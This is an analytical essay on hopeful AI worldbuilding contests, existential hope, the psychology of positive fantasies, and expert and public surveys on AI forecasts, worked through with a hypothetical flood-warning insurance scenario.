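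The flood scenario has a goal, a route to it, and some alternative routes, such as a charity that funds the pilot if insurers refuse. The alternatives make the scenario more likely as well as more hopeful. But insurers, ministers and the Environment Agency take nearly all the steps. A Treasury official could read the scenario with hope in Snyder's sense, but a tenant by the river can only wait for officials to act.

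### Existential hope

"Existential hope" had a technical meaning before the contests. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of the future, and its opposite, an existential eucatastrophe, as an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better near the end of many fairy tales.

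One of their examples is a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If a free future is worth 100, a permanent regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%, the expected value of the future is 1. On the day people escape, it rises to about 100, even if they are hungry and living in ruins.

A scenario about one day in 2035 can show how people live, but it can't easily show what is likely to happen to them later. They could be comfortable and still face a 50% chance of disaster in 2040, or they could be living in grim conditions but have just escaped that danger.

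The definition also gives pessimists more room for existential hope than optimists. If someone already puts the expected value of the future at 90 out of 100, no event can raise it by more than 10. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes eucatastrophes as events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and there may be no such event for this optimist.

The Existential Hope programme took its name from the term but uses it more loosely. It says that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed" but are possible if people act, which is close to Snyder's meaning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version doesn't require anyone to act. They suggest that the origin of life, which nobody planned, was probably an existential eucatastrophe. The flood fund fits only the programme's version, since it gives people something to do but barely changes humanity's long-term prospects.

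### A lonely day in 2035

People who agree on the facts of a future can still disagree about whether it is good. In 2026 Existential Hope released an animated short film, *A day in your life in 2035*, made with Elizabeth Cox, a former producer at the educational video maker TED-Ed. It follows an AI auditor through a day in a world where AI has gone well. In that world, breakthroughs that once took decades take years, and AI does more of the work so that people have time for what matters to them. The film was probably based on the Tool AI scenario, judging by its list of contributors.

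When the programme asked viewers what was missing, one answered that the film showed loneliness. The auditor seems to live alone, works alone and meets her friends online. Nobody else appears on her commute, and the children at the school she passes each have their own screen. She talks to one person in a natural setting and will see a friend on her day off, but the viewer thought this felt "like decoration mostly".

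The viewer doesn't doubt that the technology could exist. Even if the film-makers and the viewer agreed that the auditor would spend nine waking hours alone, one could see a peaceful day and the other a sad one, and no forecast would settle their disagreement. The comment also makes factual claims, such as that children would be healthier if they spent most of the school day together and active. The viewer also found a plot hole, since the auditor travels a long way to see a man she could apparently have phoned.

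Letting everyone choose how much company they want would not fully solve the problem, because the auditor is still alone if she goes to the office and her five colleagues stay at home. So a writer who values company has to include something that brings people together on the same day, such as a rule that the team meets every Tuesday, even though one of the five will probably resent it.

The film's choice of heroine also affects how good its world looks, because she is an AI auditor and owes her job to AI. A film set in the same city could follow a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI. If nine people gain £3,000 a year each and a tenth loses £20,000, the average person is £700 better off, and a story about any of the nine will look hopeful. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest required two day-in-the-life stories, and an organiser could ask for one of them to follow a person who lost out.

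### Does hope only select?

In a footnote to *AI in 2035*, Stadelmann argues that stories chosen for their hopefulness can still be "realistic, likely, or attainable", though critics often suspect that hope makes a scenario less realistic. He compares the choice to looking for an action film. A person who wants one looks for stories with disasters that let the hero shine, and a person who wants a future worth living in looks for stories that end well. In his view, neither preference prevents the chosen stories from being realistic.

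He is right about realism if someone checks every scenario equally well. If 100 scenarios pass a strict check and ten are hopeful, those ten are as realistic as the other 90. He calls a scenario realistic when people alive today could bring about each step by actions that are neither extreme nor highly unlikely, and a scenario with a happy ending can meet that definition.

The argument is weaker for likelihood. A person who reads only the ten hopeful scenarios can't tell how many others passed the check, so the ten are a poor basis for estimating how likely a hopeful future is.

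Real checks make mistakes, so the number of unrealistic scenarios that reach the judges matters. The table uses invented numbers. In every row, the judges accept 90% of realistic scenarios. Fewer of the hopeful scenarios are realistic, to reflect Kokotajlo's worry about convenient assumptions.

| 100 entries | Realistic entries | Unrealistic entries that judges accept | Accepted entries that are realistic |
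|---|---|---|---|
| Any ending | 40 | 20% | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Hopeful endings only | 10 | 20% | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Hopeful endings only, lenient judges | 10 | 50% | 9 of 54 (17%) |

In the second row, the judges are as strict as in the first, but two-thirds of the scenarios they accept are unrealistic. In the third row, they also forgive weak steps that lead to a pleasant outcome. A contest for thrillers about killer robots might have the same problem, since writers can also distort steps to reach a catastrophe.

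In *AI in 2035*, Stadelmann says the biggest threat to the future he describes is incumbents protecting their position, but argues that once intelligence takes little computation, "power can't hoard it easily". If computing needs fall by a factor of 1,000, a community centre can run what only a laboratory could run before. But a company with 100,000 chips can also do 1,000 times as much, so its advantage over the community centre is just as large. Lower computing needs spread power only if extra AI stops being very useful beyond some point, and the writer would have to argue for that.

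A judge can test such a step by moving it into a bleak story, where "nobody can hoard AI" becomes "nobody can keep AI from criminals". If she accepts the step there, she should accept it in the hopeful story and ask what the criminals are doing in that story too.

The selection argument fails in a different way when a brief rules out the risk. The 2022 ground rules excluded major wars, and the Existential Hope challenge assumed that AI was still a tool. Judges can check every step an entrant wrote and still miss the most doubtful one, because the organiser wrote it. The scenario is realistic only if the organiser's assumption holds. If the assumption has a 40% chance of holding, and the rest of the story has an 11% chance given that it does, the whole scenario has a chance of about 4%. Organisers could address this fairly easily by printing the assumption above each winning entry.

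### Fantasies and expectations

Supporters of hopeful contests usually argue that people who can picture a good future will work towards it. Psychologists have found that whether they do depends on how they picture it. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished positive expectations, which are judgments that a desired future is likely, from positive fantasies, which are pleasant thoughts and images of that future. They measured both, then checked how people did weeks, months or up to two years later.

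The table shows some of their correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each is a partial correlation, meaning the researchers removed the influence of the other kind of thinking.

| Participants | Later outcome | Positive expectation | Positive fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 German graduates seeking work | Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 American students with a crush | Starting a relationship | 0.55 | −0.23 |
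| 117 American psychology students | Improvement in course grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Hip-replacement patients | Movement of the hip joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |

People with positive fantasies also made less effort. The graduates among them sent out fewer applications (−0.40), and the psychology students studied less (−0.25). Students with positive expectations studied more, but graduates with positive expectations didn't send out more applications, perhaps because they thought a few would be enough.

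Oettingen and Mayer suggest that pleasant fantasies let people enjoy success in advance and hide the work it requires, whether the fantasy is about the result or about smooth progress towards it. A contest therefore can't avoid this problem just by requiring a timeline, because a timeline in which insurers, ministers and Parliament all agree on schedule is still a fantasy of smooth progress.

These studies followed people over time without randomly assigning anyone to fantasise, so something else about the people who fantasised may explain their outcomes. Without the adjustment for expectations, the correlations with fantasy were weaker, at −0.10 for both grades and romance. The researchers also reached fewer than half of the original 83 graduates at follow-up. All four studies were about personal goals, whereas no reader can create a national flood fund alone. A later review, Oettingen and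 Reininger (2016), limits the claim to goals that are hard to reach, though a good 2035 is presumably one.

Mental contrasting is a simple remedy. A person imagines one good thing about the future she wants and then one present obstacle to it. In the research that Oettingen and Gollwitzer review, people who did this and already expected to succeed committed more firmly to the goal. The exercise didn't make them more optimistic. The Existential Hope worksheet is close to this method, since students first write what gives them hope and later name an obstacle.

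*Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) found that contrasting also worked when people imagined a future they feared and then thought about the good things in the present that stood in its way. So scenarios about a feared future could also get people to act.

People are more likely to carry out a goal if they decide in advance, "If situation Y arises, I will do Z." In one experiment that Oettingen and Gollwitzer describe, about 70% of people who intended to write a report over the holidays finished it when they had such an if-then plan, compared with about 30% without one.

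### What stories do to readers

Recent experiments on AI have mostly tested bleak texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and trusted safety testing less. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and 37 times more probable for trust in safety testing. These ratios, called Bayes factors, don't measure how large the changes were. The survey used different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop in trust. The articles had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

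*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. In two of them, headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Another group read headlines about AI's benefits, but the article gives effect sizes only for the catastrophe headlines.

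The closest test of a hopeful scenario is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report on a good and a bad 2050, and others read AI-written letters about the same two futures, either from a stranger living then or from their own child. The letters increased empathy with people in 2050 by 0.63 points (stranger) and 0.54 points (child). They barely changed support for a package of climate policies (−0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale) and had no detectable effect on donations.

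The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points out of seven. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, vivid hopeful stories can weaken the positive expectations that were associated with success in the earlier studies. Perhaps the details gave parents more to doubt, or the bad future presented beside the good one made the good one look fragile.

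Keeping only parents who had read about both futures weakens the comparison. It left 659 parents in the group given the factual report but only 480 in the group given letters from their own child, and those who finished the letters may have been unusually interested.

Writing a scenario may affect people more than reading one. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote stories about their own lives under possible policy futures, with suggestions from an AI they could accept or reject. Their attitudes changed substantially on satellite cybersecurity but only weakly on science funding, and people who knew less about the issue changed more. Worldbuilding contests may therefore influence their entrants, especially beginners, more than they influence the public.

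### The flood scenario with its losers

The flood scenario needs obstacles, people who lose out and something a reader can do. In the revised version, 4,000 households on the covered streets receive their £300 before the flood of November 2035.

| Who loses | What they lose | What the scenario does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in the 2031 flood | Their lives | Forecasters can override the AI, and wardens check the gauges |
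| Insurance clerks | Their office jobs | 200 become wardens, with eight paid hours a week |
| Tenants without contents insurance | Whatever they can't carry upstairs | The law entitles them to the £300 too |
| Owners of homes on the covered streets | £10,000, if the official list takes 5% off a £200,000 house | Nothing |
| Insured households on other flood-prone streets | A levy with no payment in return | Nothing by 2035 |

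The wardens were originally volunteers, so clerks who had just lost their wages were working for nothing, although this made a cheerful detail for the reader. At £15 an hour, each warden earns £6,240 a year, still far less than an office salary. The 200 wardens together cost about £1.2 million. Adding £3.6 million for payments before one flood and two false alarms brings the levy to about 24p on each of 20 million policies.

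The tenants need the law because insurers would prefer to leave them out. With 12-hour warnings, an insurer gains £200 on average from paying an insured household but loses the full £300 on an uninsured one. The pilot loses money on any street where more than 40% of households have no insurance, and those are likely to be the poorest streets.

Some losses remain. A homeowner would need 33 payments to make up for the fall in her house's value, so she might campaign to keep her street off the list. She would be an opponent with a good reason to object, and the scenario's hero could be the neighbour who has to persuade her.

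Readers who live by a river can also start before any minister does. In the winter of 2026–27, a residents' group could record the time of every official flood warning and whether a flood followed. Three warnings on one street prove very little. Twenty groups with three warnings each would have 60, although one storm might cause several of them. The group could also make if-then plans, such as "If a warning comes after six, Sam goes to number 12 and carries Mrs Khan's things upstairs."

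The records would show whether the scenario's payments make financial sense for insurers. An insurer that pays £300 per warning and saves £1,500 per flood breaks even on insured households when one warning in five is followed by a flood. If the existing warnings are less accurate than that, the scheme needs the better forecasts that the scenario expects from AI. If they are more accurate and come early enough, the insurers could start paying households now. The scenario would then be a rather weak entry for a contest about AI, because the payments would not depend on AI.

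## What contests and surveys show about expert and public expectations

Contest entries are poor evidence of what people expect from AI, because entrants volunteer, follow a brief that asks for hope, and write for judges. The 20 finalists in 2022 were only about 4% of the people or teams that registered, and those who registered were already unusually interested in AGI.

Many entrants were also promoting their own ideas. In *Timeline to 2045* (2022), David Wood explained that a global project centred on his own "Singularity Principles" had kept AGI safe in his world. Team Harmonic AGI credited "Unity Logic", a candidate for a master algorithm. Wagner notes in *FLI podcast series "Imagine A World"* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute doesn't endorse any of the worlds, and adds that he is "totally endorsing one idea, namely my own".

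The future a person expects can differ from the one she wants and from the one she can imagine. A translator might expect AI to take most of her work by 2035, want it to halve her hours for the same pay, and be able to imagine a country where translators had won that deal. A survey can measure what she expects and wants, while a contest entry mostly shows what she can imagine. The entry is still useful because it shows which benefits she thinks of, which institutions she trusts to deliver them and which problems she leaves out.

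### Nine finalists from 2022

The count below covers nine of the 20 finalists. Eight are the worlds in the Future of Life Institute's podcast series. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* describes the ninth, by Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon. A world can count towards several features, but only those that a published summary, an interview or Wagner's guide to the finalists clearly includes. The numbers are minimums, because the full entries may contain features that these descriptions leave out.

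| Feature of the imagined world | Worlds out of nine |
|---|---|
| Governments, regulators or an international body control or oversee the most powerful AI | 4 |
| AGI is largely independent of human control | 2 |
| One company controls the only AGI | 1 |
| Countries cooperate to make AI safe | 3 |
| Makers or regulators keep AGI away from most people | 2 |
| AGI is safe largely because of its own good character | 2 |
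| There is a new kind of government or international body | 5 |
| Technology brings people closer to one another | 4 |
| Something definite happens to jobs or incomes | 4 |
| Conflict or deep division remains | 4 |

The most surprising result is that only one of these worlds, "Hall of Mirrors", clearly leaves AGI under a company's control, and it is also the bleakest. Companies were building the most powerful AI in 2022 and still are, and the ground rules didn't require teams to take it away from them. The other teams mostly preferred public bodies, often ones that don't exist yet. "AI for the People", for example, has government by sortition, or choosing officials by lot.

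Two worlds rely on AGI being good. Rapple's AGI, TAI, connects directly to nearly every human brain and isn't under direct human control, but people trust it because they think it helps them live better. In the Nairobi team's world, AGIs are raised with constant, kind human company. Children raised that way sometimes turn out badly, and the team seems to have allowed for this. Wagner reports that the team also considered built-in limits, such as an aversion to self-improvement or a maximum thinking speed. Those limits probably explain why nothing goes wrong better than the upbringing does.

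"Crossing Points" has the most direct account of work of the nine. Most manual jobs disappear, and access to AGI is heavily regulated. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* (2023), people in that world keep their old blind spots and shortcomings. They also still want to fight wars, so countries fight in a virtual arena. Rapple replaces ordinary money with "Contribucks", which people earn by helping others and which lose value over time. That would make it hard to save for old age, when many people can contribute less.

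The descriptions of the other five worlds include nothing definite about jobs or incomes. All entrants had to answer a question about wealth, so the omission partly reflects what podcasters and journalists found interesting. It still affects what the public learns from a contest, because far more people will read a summary than a 23-year timeline.

The entrants named closeness as a benefit about as often as any other. The Future of Life Institute's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?* (2023) describes "Peace Through Prophecy" as "arguably about community". The institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* (2023) presents "Computing Counsel", which is about AI advisers, as an alternative to a lonely future of unfulfilling online contact. Rapple has people share one another's experiences directly, and the Nairobi team lets them join "digital nations"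 wherever they live. In "AI for the People", humans can also talk with animals.

### Seven worlds set in 2035

Existential Hope's gallery previews each 2035 world with its first 14 words. This count covers the seven real entries on the gallery's first page, as shown in *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*. These entries were chosen for convenience rather than at random.

Four of the seven entries open with something ordinary people need or could use: healthcare, clean energy, lifelong education, and the ability to write software by talking to an AI. Two open with the end of corporate networks or digital monopolies, much as the 2022 teams took AGI away from companies in their scenarios. "Promptopia 2035" opens by explaining that AI is mainly Tool AI, which the brief had already asked entrants to assume.

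None of the seven openings mentions jobs, although the brief told entrants that automation had badly disrupted office work. The entrants seem to have treated job losses as background, since people tend to open with what they find most attractive. But fourteen words leave little room, and the entrants may have dealt with unemployment later.

In April 2026, Existential Hope published *What's the best technology that doesn't exist yet?*, an analysis of more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures. Because the question is about technology, it leaves little room for answers such as a court or a tax. People who write essays on positive futures are also more hopeful than most, or at least more interested in the subject. Their answers can show what enthusiasts imagine and want, but only a survey can estimate how many other people agree.

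### How big, and how soon

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked the same groups about AI every month or so since 2025. Its first waves included 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from industry. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of these members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weighted the public group's answers to match the population.

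In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a combined 70% chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity. The superforecasters' total was about 66%, and the public expected less.

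Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. But the scale measures how much AI changes society, not whether the change is good, so someone who expects AI to kill everybody could put all her probability on level 10.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

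Multiplying by 80% gives a better idea of the overall forecast, which is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. They still imply that the typical expert sees a less than 20% chance of AGI by 2035.

The definition of AGI is also demanding. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. An AI might meet the first standard years before the second, since outperforming nine lawyers in ten is easier than outperforming the best lawyer.

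Forecasts about nearer events are easier to check. METR measures AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks they can complete. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

All three forecasts look slow. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, so AI needed about 2.4 doublings to reach eight hours. METR reported in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours after 17 months, in autumn 2027. Before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which moves the date to early 2027. The panellists may have expected progress to slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's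 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts instead believe AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

The superforecasters now forecast slightly earlier dates than the experts on both questions, with a median year of 2047 for AGI. They were the more sceptical group in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

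### Experts against experts

Statements about what experts think hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between their central guesses, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Suppose two experts forecast when a milestone will arrive. One centres her forecast on 2040 and the other on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Each centre is ten years from their average of 2050, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100. If the experts talked until they both centred their forecasts on 2050, they would remove half of the total variance but still be quite unsure.

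Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of warnings from the heads of leading AI companies that superintelligence is imminent. Those leaders know more about their own systems than most economists do, but they also need to attract investment. Neither fact shows who is right, but the experts' slow start on METR's tasks is a reason not to dismiss the leaders.

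The wording of a question can itself produce differences. In the first wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers complained in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

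The two statements aren't equivalent. An expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks everyone would recognise it, should answer 23%. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, should also answer 23%, even though she sees no chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) also argues that even the "slow" scenario describes AGI or something close to it. If so, a panellist who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched her view. She could still sensibly choose "slow", because the question asked only for the best match, but her answer wouldn't show how slow she expected progress to be.

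*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger example, from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave even odds only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the wording seems to be the only plausible explanation for the 69-year gap. The survey is now too old to be a good guide to current opinion, but the warning about wording still applies.

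### Where the public parts company with experts

Pew Research Center compared experts and the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 American experts, found through AI conferences, from August to October 2024. The table shows its results beside those of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 wave. All the forecasts are about the next 20 years.

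| Answer | Experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 56% | 17% | Pew |
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 42.0% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | Pew |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% | Forecasting Research Institute |
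| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | Pew |

Experts are more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but the gap on AI's overall effect is 39 percentage points in one and about 16 in the other. The gaps differ almost entirely because the public answered differently in the two surveys. The institute's regular participants may be more comfortable with technology than the average American, in ways that weighting by age or education can't correct. This is a more likely explanation than Americans warming to AI between 2024 and 2026. Pew also let people say that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure, and about half the public did.

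A hopeful scenario that treats lost jobs as a detail, as the openings in the 2035 gallery seem to, is closer to the experts' outlook than to the public's. It may appeal to an AI researcher but put off a call-centre worker.

Most people in both groups expect AI to make relationships worse. Superforecasters are less pessimistic, at 50.9%. The 2022 finalists wrote almost the reverse, naming closeness as one of the main things AI would bring. These results don't contradict each other, because people often wish most for what they expect to lose. But a writer can't assume readers will believe in a closer society just because they want one.

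People also agree that they want more control, but this doesn't show whether they expect to get it. In the summer of 2022, Anderson and Rainie asked 540 technology experts whether AI systems would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions by 2035. In *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), they reported that 44% said yes and 56% said no. The experts answered before ChatGPT came out and were not a random sample. Still, most of them doubted something close to the premise of the Existential Hope challenge, which opened four years later.

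Experts can write hopefully when asked for a vision. Hundreds of thinkers wrote about the online world of 2035 for Pew Research Center's *Visions of the Internet in 2035* (2022), which includes a prediction, in one heading, that people and organisations will become "better versions of themselves". For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), Elon University in North Carolina asked about 300 experts the more neutral question of how AI would change what it is like to be human. Half expected changes for better and worse equally, 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% expected mostly good ones. More of them expected harm than benefit to empathy, mental well-being and deep thinking, while more expected benefit than harm to curiosity, problem-solving and creativity.

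The 2026 panel shows roughly the same pattern. Experts in both think AI will help people solve problems but doubt that it will help them get along.

### Outside the United States

Most of these surveys are American, whereas the 2022 contest drew teams from 44 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 Pew survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about AI's growing use in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Mainly American judges could therefore misjudge how much reassurance readers in other countries need.

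In the median country in the same survey, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, while 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The global bodies in "To Light" and "Core Central" would need the support of people who distrust at least one of the powers that set them up. A scenario could address this by having national regulators inspect AI at home and share their results, which is less ambitious than a world alliance but requires less trust in foreign governments.

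The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collects more open-ended views from thousands of people in over 70 countries through its Global Dialogues. In 2025 it ran a contest for work based on the data. According to its *Global Dialogues Challenge*, more than 500 people from 30 countries took part, producing stories, games, films and research. Judges scored the entries on storytelling, creativity and applicability.

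The entry that won the applicability prize maps attitudes in more than 40 countries. The team behind it concluded that people in richer countries focus on the ethics of AI, while people in poorer countries focus on its economic effects. The team also concluded that people who distrust institutions are more sceptical of AI, whatever its technical merits. These are the team's interpretations, not official survey results. The overall winner turned the data into a detective game that teaches children why a family in rural India might welcome AI diagnosis while a family that lived under a dictatorship fears facial recognition.

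The organiser of a worldbuilding contest could borrow this idea by telling entrants what people in a particular country said they wanted and feared, and asking for a 2035 that those people would recognise. Entrants would still be self-selected, but their stories would include other people's hopes as well as their own.

### The contest worlds beside the forecasts

No survey covers an entire world from a contest entry, and few include questions about 2035 specifically. The next table matches common features of these worlds to the closest available question. The treaty estimate comes from the 2023 AI Pathways workshop, where only a handful of people answered each question.

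| Feature | Closest forecast by experts | Likely by 2035? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a full day's programming task reliably | Median date of 2030 | Yes |
| AI changes society as much as electricity did | 70% by 2040 | Perhaps, since 2035 allows less time |
| AI helps people solve problems | 72.7% expect this within 20 years | Probably |
| AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | No |
| People easily control most decisions that involve AI | 44% expected this by 2035 | Doubtful |
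| The US and China agree to be open about large AI training runs | 16% by 2030 | Doubtful |
| AI brings people closer together | 68.4% expect the opposite within 20 years | No |

The 70%, 20% and 16% are probabilities, while the 72.7%, 44% and 68.4% are shares of experts who chose an answer. If the 68.4% who expect relationships to suffer each think it only slightly more likely than not, the panel as a whole is far from sure.

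The experts' doubt about AGI is the least certain entry in the table, because they have previously underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. It also matters less for a 2035 contest than for the 2022 one, which required entrants to assume AGI by 2040 at the latest. The Existential Hope challenge asks entrants to assume only powerful AI tools, which most of the panel expects.

The harder parts of a 2035 scenario to write are those that depend on people: who stays in control, whether rival governments agree, and whether neighbours see more of one another. Better benchmark scores wouldn't resolve the experts' doubts about these. A writer who wants to depict a closer society could start with why people expect a lonelier one. If they expect teenagers to prefer chatbots to friends, for example, the scenario needs a school, law or product that changes how teenagers spend their free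 time.

Organisers could also find out how far entrants share these doubts by asking them, after the deadline, how likely they think their world is, how much they would like to live in it, and what they expect instead. Entrants would have no reason to overstate their confidence if the judges never saw the answers. With 144 teams, the survey would have been small and its respondents an unusual group, but it would have recorded what they expected and wanted as well as what they could imagine.
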